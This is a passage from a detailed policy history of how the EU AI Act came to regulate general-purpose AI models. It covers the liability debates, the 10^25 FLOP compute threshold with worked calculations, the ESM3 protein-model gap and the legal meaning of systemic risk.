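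Edwards proposed joint responsibility, modelled on European data-protection law, under which courts divide duties among organisations that control the same data. Companies that put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would also have a right to see its training or testing data. She did not want to move all the responsibility onto the developer, because nobody can fully assess the risks of a facial recognition system without knowing whether it will, for example, check visitors at a prison or track shoppers for advertising. She wrote the paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which was still drawing on it in a briefing for the trilogue (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023).

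The Future of Life Institute (FLI) focused more on the model itself. A flaw in a general-purpose system could affect many products at once, which FLI (2022) called a "single failure mode". It gave the example of an anti-Muslim bias that researchers had found in one such system and that could spread to news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. In a passage quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), FLI also argued that software spreads to new areas faster than the EU can pass laws, so the AI Act should cover these systems by default and require their creators to share responsibility.

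Rights organisations were as concerned about discrimination as safety groups were. In June 2022 Uuk and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an article, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof ...* (2022), which argued that leaving general-purpose AI systems out of the law endangered both fundamental rights and safety.

By then France had replaced the Slovenian article. The new text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Developers of such systems would have to meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, instructions, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They would also have to check their own compliance and help companies that built on their systems comply. Because general-purpose systems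 have no specific intended purpose, developers were to read "possible use" wherever these requirements mentioned the intended purpose.

The French text also let a developer opt out of these duties if it explicitly and in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion was invalid if the developer had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system.

The French text may owe something to both FLI and Edwards. It applied Article 15 to general-purpose systems, which Tegmark had asked Parliament to do ten days before Edwards's paper came out. Its recital called for "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", which is close to Edwards's argument. But Tegmark spoke to a different institution, and the timing alone doesn't show that French officials had read either of them.

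The Council's final position kept the opt-out but delayed the duties until the Commission had adapted the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems through an implementing act, a detailed measure that the law empowers it to adopt.

Legal scholars disagreed about what the opt-out would do. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, thought that developers of versatile models could rarely use it, because they would know that someone was likely to put the model to a high-risk use and so could not exclude such uses in good faith. These developers would have to assess the risks that every possible high-risk use posed to health, safety and every fundamental right. The three scholars argued that this seemed "to border on the impossible", that much of the work would concern products nobody would ever build, and that only companies as rich as Google,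 Meta or Microsoft could afford it.

Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, feared the reverse. They argued that because developers could avoid the duties by adding a line to the instructions, their incentive to make a model safe from the start was potentially "close to zero". Which prediction was right depended on how strictly courts and authorities would read "good faith". They never had to decide, because negotiators dropped the opt-out for developers during the trilogue.

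### ChatGPT and Parliament's answer

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who was the main author of the 2021 proposal, later blamed much of what followed on this timing. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a Silicon Continent commentary critical of the law, summarises his September 2025 interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. He described "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios", to which FLI contributed with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. According to this account, legislators wanted a result before their terms ended in 2024, so they added a section on general-purpose models to an almost finished law without adapting its risk categories.

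Uuk thinks this story is incomplete. In his view the gap was already known, and ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore".

The drafts support Uuk on the decision to cover general-purpose AI, which France had proposed six months before ChatGPT was released. They also support Mazzini on the form the rules took, because the duties in every Council text up to December 2022 still depended on a possible high-risk use. Duties attached to the model itself came only later. Neither man is neutral, since Mazzini drafted the proposal that had the gap and Uuk's organisation campaigned to fill it.

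Parliament first considered extending the list of high-risk uses. In February 2023 the press reported a plan to add AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing, unless a person reviewed it and took legal responsibility for it. Hacker and colleagues argued that this would make ChatGPT a high-risk system when parents used it to write a birthday invitation and forgot to check the text, but not when a troll army used it for a hate campaign and carefully reviewed the output.

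Helberger and Diakopoulos doubted that any such list could work. They argued that general-purpose systems differ from older ones in having no fixed context and in how many people use them, and that nobody could yet predict the resulting risks. They proposed a separate "general-risk" category with its own duties. Providers of very large models would also have to check regularly for harmful effects, as the EU's Digital Services Act already required of the largest online platforms.

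They also wanted authorities to review the contracts between developers and their customers. OpenAI was already writing its own list of riskier uses, such as health care and finance, and imposing conditions on them. Some of these uses were not on the AI Act's list, so OpenAI was doing part of the legislators' work through its terms of service.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and put duties on the model itself. Article 28b covered every "foundation model", in roughly Stanford's sense of the term. The developer of such a model had to:

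- assess and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- maintain appropriate levels of performance, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and have independent experts verify them;
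- limit energy use, write documentation for companies that build on the model, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Safety researchers use the word "corrigibility" for a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. Its presence suggests that someone involved in the drafting knew these researchers' work, but the word appears in neither Article 53 nor Article 55 of the final law.

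### Layered duties

Philipp Hacker thought Parliament was moving in the right direction but still asking too much. The April 2023 version of his paper with Engel and Mauer had said that the law should generally regulate applications and leave the pre-trained model alone, apart from rules against discrimination. By May, when he testified to a committee of the German parliament, the proposal had three layers, which Hacker (2023), in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, set out:

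1. minimum standards for every large generative model, including transparency, cybersecurity and some duties on training data;
2. the full high-risk rules, with formal risk management, only where someone uses a model for a high-risk purpose;
3. duties on companies along the chain to give one another the information they need to comply.

In the hiring example, the developer would secure the model and examine its data for bias. The toolmaker would manage the risks of ranking applicants, and the developer would have to help. Hacker compared this with the rules for screws, which must meet aerospace standards if they go into a spacecraft but not if a hardware shop sells them for general use.

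In his view, Article 28b ignored this distinction because it made every developer assess risks before anyone knew how customers would use the model. He considered this "tantamount to classifying foundation models as high-risk per se". He also noted that the article's parts on data and cooperation were in line with the paper's suggestions. This does not show that the paper influenced the article, because Edwards and others had been asking for similar things.

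The screw analogy works well for harms that depend on the use, but less well for a model that can help someone design a weapon. The model already has that ability when the developer releases it, and no legitimate customer has to add anything. FLI increasingly cited such abilities to argue for duties on developers. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, argued that training on massive datasets gives models unexpected capabilities, which could make chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaper to develop. They said developers should deal with the danger at its source because they understood their models best and had the money to act.

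Brakel and Uuk therefore wanted to go further than Parliament. They asked for outside assessment before release, and for developers to check who their customers were and whether those customers used the model as declared. They also wanted to abolish the Council's opt-out and extend Article 28b to all general-purpose systems. They warned that a developer might otherwise stop other companies from building on its model just to keep it out of the "foundation model" category.

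### Stanford's grading of the developers

The day after Parliament's vote, Stanford's CRFM published a test of how well existing models would meet the draft. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, found 22 requirements for foundation models in Parliament's text and chose the 12 that they could assess from public information. Three concerned data, two concerned computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment. They scored each requirement from 0 to 4, so the highest possible total was 48.

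The two lead authors separately scored ten developers, each on its main model, and the whole team then settled the differences. Agreement between the two scorers was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. (On this measure, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.)

BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project and the company Hugging Face, came first with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 had 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, according to Tech Brew (2023). Anthropic had 7 and the German company Aleph Alpha came last with 5, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). Most developers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. The draft required developers to explain why they had left some risks unmitigated, but none did.

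Developers that released their models openly tended to disclose more about data and computing. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, got 19 of 20 points in those areas. Companies that kept their models closed did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 got 11 of 12. Adding up the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gave a total of 42. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that developers could realistically comply, because one company or another was already doing most of what the draft required.

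That conclusion holds only for the 12 requirements the researchers tested. They left out some of the most demanding ones, which outsiders could not check, and acknowledged that their scores understated the difficulty of full compliance. They also based their scoring scales on their own reading of an unfinished law. Above all, the exercise measured what companies published, so a developer with careful internal safety tests but little public documentation would score badly. The results date from June 2023 and do not show how well the same companies comply today.

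The grading gave legislators evidence of what developers were actually doing, which the legal papers could not provide. It also connected three later chairs of the Code. Bommasani was its first author, and the acknowledgements list Schaake for feedback and Anderljung for discussions.

### The opposition of November 2023

The trilogue seemed close to a solution in the autumn. According to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, negotiators appeared to agree on 24 October on tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, and Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, presented a draft on 5 November. Four days later, at a meeting of a Council working party, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models.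 Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

The three governments wanted the AI Act to regulate applications and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models. They hoped to protect Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors. They also objected on principle to rules for a technology as such, because the law was supposed to regulate risky uses. This objection had academic support, since Hacker and colleagues had said something similar in April, although Hacker had since changed his position.

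Jascha Bareis criticised the plan in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), arguing that it moved the costs of compliance and liability from a few large developers to thousands of small companies and public agencies. He also asked how self-regulation could be mandatory without sanctions. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that an AI Act that did not cover foundation models would be a "historic failure".

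Industry was divided too. Stanford CRFM surveyed the positions on 1 December and found that members of the trade association DigitalEurope opposed a tiered regime, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted requirements on foundation models. Many small companies build on other people's models, so they had good reason to want those models' developers to share the work of complying.

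The experts largely agreed on this point, though for different reasons. CRFM's survey listed Bengio, Hacker, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and FLI as supporters of duties on developers. Hacker used the idea of the "least-cost avoider" from the economic analysis of law, which gives a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Correcting an error once in the model costs less than correcting it in a thousand products. FLI supported the duties because the models were unpredictable, and CRFM because the companies that made them were secretive.

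FLI, CRFM and Hacker agreed that developers must not be exempt, but disagreed about which models the rules should cover and what developers should do. FLI wanted outside assessment of all general-purpose systems. CRFM proposed public disclosure for all commercial foundation models, with audits and adversarial testing only for those with a large impact on society. Hacker had wanted to require formal risk management only once someone used a model for a high-risk purpose.

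### The December compromise

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the compromise kept the tiers but softened the duties, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and introduced codes of practice that developers could use to show compliance. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The final law has the same two tiers and identifies the upper one mainly by the computing power used in training.

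This looks much like CRFM's plan of a week earlier, and Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) says that its researchers "extensively engaged with EU legislators" after the June grading. The similarity is still weak evidence that the plan changed the outcome, because CRFM had built the plan as a compromise between the negotiators' existing positions, and Spain had proposed two tiers first. CRFM had also wanted to identify the top tier by a model's impact on society, but legislators chose a different main test.

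In his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) welcomed the deal but called its minimum standards "extremely toothless". He wanted adversarial testing of all foundation models, because even smaller ones might help with malware or with biological and chemical terrorism. Seven months earlier, he had objected to making developers assess "hypothetical risks that may never materialize". To show that more regulation was affordable, he cited a study by The Future Society, which put compliance at roughly 1% of development costs for quite advanced models. A legal scholar was now openly using a safety organisation's evidence, although too late to affect the deal.

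The hiring company gained less than Edwards had asked for. Article 53 entitles it to information about the model's capabilities and limits, but not to the training data. The article also does not require the developer to test the model for bias in recruitment. The company still has to vouch for a model it cannot retrain, though it now has some documentation.

Intended purpose also remained in the rules for AI systems, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe as a separate framework from the one for models. This matters when a recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot instead of using a specialised tool. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of such chatbots were already excluding high-risk uses in their terms to reduce their obligations, much as the Council's opt-out would have allowed developers to do.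 Under Article 25, as adopted in 2024, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Here, that could be the recruiter's employer, which may never have considered itself an AI provider.

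## The computing-power threshold

The December deal identified models with systemic risk mainly by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

### Why safety researchers proposed compute

Safety researchers wanted a trigger that would work before a model reached the public. Developers know roughly how much computation a model will take before it exists and can be tested, because they have to reserve the chips and plan the training. Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, proposed a compute threshold to the trilogue negotiators on behalf of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG). Bas argued that compute was easy to measure, that authorities could monitor it, and that it correlated strongly with a model's performance. A high threshold would also spare smaller companies, which could justify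 stricter duties for the few that crossed it.

The evidence for the correlation comes from scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between the resources that go into a language model and how well it predicts the next word. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a plot of 231 language models in which models trained with more compute clearly make better predictions. Compute is a much less reliable guide to any single ability, which is a weakness in a safety rule because the worry is often about a specific ability, such as helping someone to make a weapon.

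For a standard language model, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only those.

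Two examples fall on either side of the line:

- A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.
- A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

Meta released models of about these sizes in 2024. A developer could raise the smaller one above the threshold without making it larger, by training it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

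A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of their capacity in use. Erben and colleagues suggested that providers should report both estimates, because a large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false declaration.

### Where 10^25 came from

Parliament's position of June 2023 already gave compute a minor role. It required developers to document the computing power they used and the future AI Office to issue guidelines on what counted as a "large training run". In early October the Commission suggested two tiers for foundation models to the negotiators. One Commission source said that "size could be a criterion" for telling them apart, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). RCG proposed a figure for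 the threshold the same month, and two more had been proposed by early December.

| Date in 2023 | Proposed by | Threshold | Models above it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | RCG | 10^24 FLOP | Seven, according to Bas |
| 28 November | Spanish presidency of the Council | 10^26 FLOP | None publicly known |
| 6–8 December | Trilogue negotiators | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others, according to Hacker |

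The Spanish presidency's figure appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the member states' ambassadors. Four weeks earlier, President Biden had used the same figure in an executive order that required American developers to report their largest training runs. Spain may have copied it, but the note does not explain the choice.

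A threshold of 10^26 alone would have left the upper tier empty at first, so the presidency added a test based on a model's reach. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to a model, the law would presume that it had a significant impact on the internal market, which would also place the model in the upper tier.

The negotiators changed both parts within ten days. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relies on a Euractiv report, describes a compromise text that automatically classified models above 10^25 FLOP. The number of business users had moved to a new annex, where it was one of several criteria the AI Office could consider when designating individual models.

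There seems to be no public testimony on who lowered the figure or why they stopped at 10^25. The closest account is Techzine's summary of a Commission press conference after the deal, *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. Officials said the criterion was meant to include important generative models, but they had not written the rules "with certain companies in mind". Erben and colleagues, whose study had input from the AI Office, wrote only that legislators "likely" wanted to capture the most advanced models of the time.

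The number plausibly came from the Commission. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that the agreed approach to foundation models was close to the Commission's compromise proposal. But that describes the approach as a whole and does not establish where the number came from.

The evidence that RCG influenced the threshold is also incomplete. RCG asked for a compute threshold several weeks before one appeared in the presidency's text, but legislators adopted neither its number nor its term "frontier model", and they could have taken the idea from the American order. The later contact is better documented. Erben and colleagues thanked Jonas Schuett and Bas for their feedback. Jaime Sevilla, one of the study's four authors, directs Epoch AI, the research group whose data Bas had used to count the models above 10^24.

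Experts disagreed about the threshold straight away. Hacker thought 10^25 was too high because so few models exceeded it. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted instead that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had anticipated. He pointed out that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and guessed that the French company Mistral was among those above the threshold.

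### Google's alternative

*Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a Google lobbying paper that Corporate Europe Observatory published, opposed any threshold based on size. Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same, and it said developers were constantly changing all three. It cited LLaMA and Mistral 7B as small models that performed surprisingly well. It also argued that a compute threshold would treat two models with the same training compute identically, even if only one had gone through careful data checks and safety testing.

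Google also doubted that the number of users was a good measure of a model's impact. A model with few users could have large-scale consequences if those users made decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another model for trivial tasks. Google proposed evaluating what models could do, which it compared to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting how it was built. Under its proposal, experts, companies and regulators would develop the tests together, and voluntary codes would contain the details.

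Much of the technical criticism was sound, and Erben and colleagues made several of the same points two years later. The alternative was weaker because it would have made the law's scope depend on tests that did not yet exist and that the regulated companies would have helped to write. Google admitted that benchmarks in this field were "still very nascent".

The crash-test comparison also overlooks that the law must first specify which vehicles need the test. The compute threshold does this for AI models, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models that exceed it. Google also wanted the tests to account for a model's safety features, although it acknowledged that some release methods let people remove safety filters.

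### From proxy to legal presumption

The final law uses capability as its formal criterion, as Google wanted. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can assess with "indicators and benchmarks". Compute is used only in Article 51(2), as grounds for presuming that a model has such capabilities.

Researchers who use compute as a proxy expect exceptions on both sides of any line. Under the AI Act, a provider above the line can contest the presumption but has to prove that its model is an exception, while below the line the burden of proof is on the Commission. The threshold's legal effect is therefore much stronger than the correlation behind it.

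The process starts when the provider notifies the Commission. The two-week notification period can begin as soon as the provider knows that its model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimated that developers normally know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. An early notification gives the AI Office time to prepare, but it can contain little information about the risks of a model that has not yet been trained.

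The same timing makes it hard to rebut the presumption. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, because of its specific characteristics, "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, these arguments have to concern the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A provider that notifies before training can only forecast these capabilities. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier.

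The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after the scientific panel sends it a "qualified alert". Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
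- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and how easily it learns new tasks;
- its reach in the internal market, which the law presumes to be high from 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

The presidency's figure of 10,000 remained, but reaching it is no longer enough to put a model in the upper tier. Companies can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if they have new reasons.

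Researchers can revise a proxy whenever new data come in, but the Commission has to adopt a delegated act to change the figure in Article 51. A delegated act amends limited parts of a law, and Parliament or the Council can block it. The Spanish presidency had preferred an implementing act, which gives member states more say while the Commission is preparing the measure. The legislators expected the figure to become outdated, and Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to update it.

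### Efficiency, reasoning and legal certainty

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP today can therefore do more than one trained with the same compute in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this a practical concern in early 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a comment that many models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

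The threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to catch every model that can do a certain kind of harm, but it has to rise with the most advanced models if the aim is to watch those. Bas had foreseen pressure both to lower the threshold and to raise it, the latter because regulators would come to understand older models better and could then worry about them less. In defence of a compute threshold, Erben and colleagues noted that developers had generally used efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of cutting their spending, so the most advanced models still tended to be the ones trained with the most compute.

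The computation that developers now use after the initial training is harder to account for. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeed. The basic formula leaves out the computation used to generate those attempts. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage. They added that they would probably not have predicted the shift a year earlier.

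Recital 111 of the AI Act partly solves this by counting the computation used in activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. These activities include reinforcement learning, so a developer has to add its computation to the total. Erben and colleagues proposed counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter changes unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. The European Commission (2025) devoted an annex of its guidelines to counting training compute.

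The total excludes run-time computation. A reasoning model can often solve a harder problem by working on it for longer, and the customer may decide how long. The provider cannot know before release how much computation the model will use at run time, and the amount could vary greatly between customers. Including it would remove the threshold's main advantage, which is that a company can calculate in advance whether its model will exceed it. Benchmarks could measure the improvement from longer reasoning, but only once the model exists.

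Lawyers value predictability because a company should know which duties apply to it before it spends millions on training. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article in the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, supports a clear numerical threshold for this reason but describes FLOP as a poor metric. The think tank CERRE (2025) objected that relying on a single number departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a particular technology works. The Spanish presidency had called its own text technology-neutral because it covered general-purpose models of every kind.

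The threshold is also less clear than it looks, because developers had no standard method for measuring compute across different types of model when Erben and colleagues wrote their study. They warned that any rule about what to count would give companies a reason to design their training around it. A lawyer may well prefer an imperfect number to an open-ended test of capability, but only if two companies doing the same training arrive at the same number.

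### The 10^23 criterion and ESM3

The Commission's rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission first suggested 10^22, and the final guidelines added the condition that a model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

By the formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or filling in missing parts of a picture, however much compute went into them.

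The language condition excludes most chess programs and weather models. It also excludes ESM3, a protein-design model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters partial information about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. This can help researchers develop vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone make a biological weapon.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided making and using such a weapon into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They called these judgements subjective and did not test them in experiments. Other researchers doubt that current biological models add much to the real-world danger. The legal gap exists in either case, because the provider has no duty under Article 55 to assess that danger.

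The AI Act itself is ambiguous about such models. Recital 98 treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of self-supervised training as general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can use it only for a model that already counts as general-purpose, and the guidelines exclude models of "physical systems".

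Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the Commission's criterion. This is almost certainly a mistake. They say this version was trained on 771 billion tokens, which by the formula would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available to customers only through a service with safety filters.

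The smallest version of ESM3, the one that anyone can download, would apparently meet neither the compute criterion nor the language condition. Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language condition, but that alone would not be enough to cover this version. They also propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b), or that legislators allow the Commission to designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose.

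They also suggest using other EU laws, such as export controls or the proposed Biotech Act. This seems to suit a protein model better than stretching the word "general-purpose" to cover it. Bas had warned in October 2023 that some narrow systems, including models for drug discovery, carried significant risks at low levels of compute, and the compute threshold was never likely to cover them.

### The dispute over an update

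In a document dated 20 January 2025, before the duties applied, the French government called for an urgent review of the threshold and an update by 2 August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). If Clark was right about Mistral's compute, a higher threshold could have spared a French company the stricter duties.

Erben and colleagues later argued on technical grounds for raising the threshold to 10^26, the presidency's original figure. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. In their view, a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year and suggested linking it to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in that run.

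The study, which the Joint Research Centre published as independent advice, does not represent the Commission's position. Its recommendation also depends on whether the threshold should give regulators early warning of new capabilities or cover every model that has reached a certain level, a question Erben and colleagues left open. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a threshold that rises as those models advance. Someone worried about a fixed danger, such as help with a weapon, has less reason to think a model becomes safer when a competitor builds a larger one.

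The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) summarised an internal note from February 2026 in which the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year. Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments wanted one, and that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the following months.

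As of early December 2026, the threshold still seems to be 10^25. The amending Regulation of July 2026 did not change Article 51, and the Commission does not appear to have changed the figure since. The largest models are now trained with far more compute than the threshold. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, fast enough to increase tenfold in about 18 months.

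The same number is now controversial in the United States. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed 10^25 cutoff for American safety rules because it could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported his estimate that leading models were at about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times higher. If he is right, setting the European threshold at a tenth of the largest run would put it at about 10^26.

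Recent counts of the models above 10^25 differ. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology website, reported in April that Epoch AI's database contained 12 notable ones. In May, the site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave a figure of more than 30, citing Epoch AI through another outlet. The two counts probably include different kinds of model, since such a large increase in one month is unlikely. The latest available figure is therefore more than 30, but it is not firm. An official count would have to come from the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission is required to publish.

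An authority that only reads documents could manage even the higher number of models. Testing them would be harder, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Raising the threshold would let those staff concentrate on fewer models. It would also exempt every model between 10^25 and 10^26 from the stricter duties unless the Commission designated it individually, and the February note had given work on the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority.

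## The legal definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines the "systemic risks" that a provider must assess and reduce if its model passes the compute threshold. Bank supervisors and platform regulators were already using the term for other things, and AI safety researchers had a related idea under another name.

### Three meanings of the term

In finance, a risk is systemic if one failure can set off others, as when the collapse of local banks in the 1930s spread through the financial system. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) quotes a widely cited definition by Kaufman and Scott, which refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". After the 2008 crisis, the EU put a similar idea into its law on financial supervision. By this standard, a bank can lose billions without creating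 a systemic risk if the losses stay with that bank.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) lists systemic risks instead of defining the term. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess four kinds of risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to minors, public health and well-being. These risks count as systemic even if they don't threaten to make a system collapse. According to the DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that the spread of failures between connected parts is not decisive under the DSA. It matters only if it adds to the scale and impact of the harm.

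Safety researchers worry about extreme harm from a single capable model. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung (later a vice-chair of the Code) and others proposed regulating models that might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Such a model could cause extreme harm without malfunctioning or having millions of users, for example by helping one person make a weapon.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, which Cornelia Kutterer wrote soon after the December deal, traces how the Act moved from "high" to "systemic" risk. High risk applied to particular uses, such as recruitment, while systemic risk is by nature not tied to any one use. Kutterer thought the new category still fitted the law's risk-based approach. The category's structure came from the DSA, which has general duties for all platforms and heavier ones for the largest. She suggested that time pressure, the debate about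 existential risk and the resemblance to content moderation on platforms all contributed to the result.

The meanings can overlap. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors financial stability in the EU, issued its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models*. The warning lists the AI Act among the relevant laws. If a model helped someone attack software that many banks share, both a bank supervisor and a safety researcher could call the risk systemic. Discrimination in hiring is harder to fit into either of those meanings, though it fits easily into the DSA's.

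### How the definition changed

An earlier proposal from the Spanish presidency, quoted by AlgorithmWatch, described "high-impact" foundation models as ones that "can disseminate systemic risks". The presidency's note of 28 November 2023, published by the Council of the European Union, contained a full definition. Negotiators had a different definition by 6 December, in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), and the wording changed again before the law was final.

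| Element | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Compromise text of 6 December 2023 | Final Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "Specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models | Same | Same |
| Effect on the market | Potential for serious negative impact on "products, capital and services" | Significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach" | Significant impact on the Union market due to the models' reach "or due to" the negative effects below |
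| Interests at stake | Society as a whole, including national security, public policy and public health | "And with" harm to fundamental rights, safety, public security, public health or the whole of society | Same interests |
| Spread | Not mentioned | Can spread at scale across the value chain | Same |

All three texts require a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The law measures those capabilities against the most advanced models, so this condition ties systemic risk to the frontier of the technology. The condition's author is unknown. According to Kutterer, the presidency's proposals and an unpublished Commission text both guided the deal, and the condition could have come from either.

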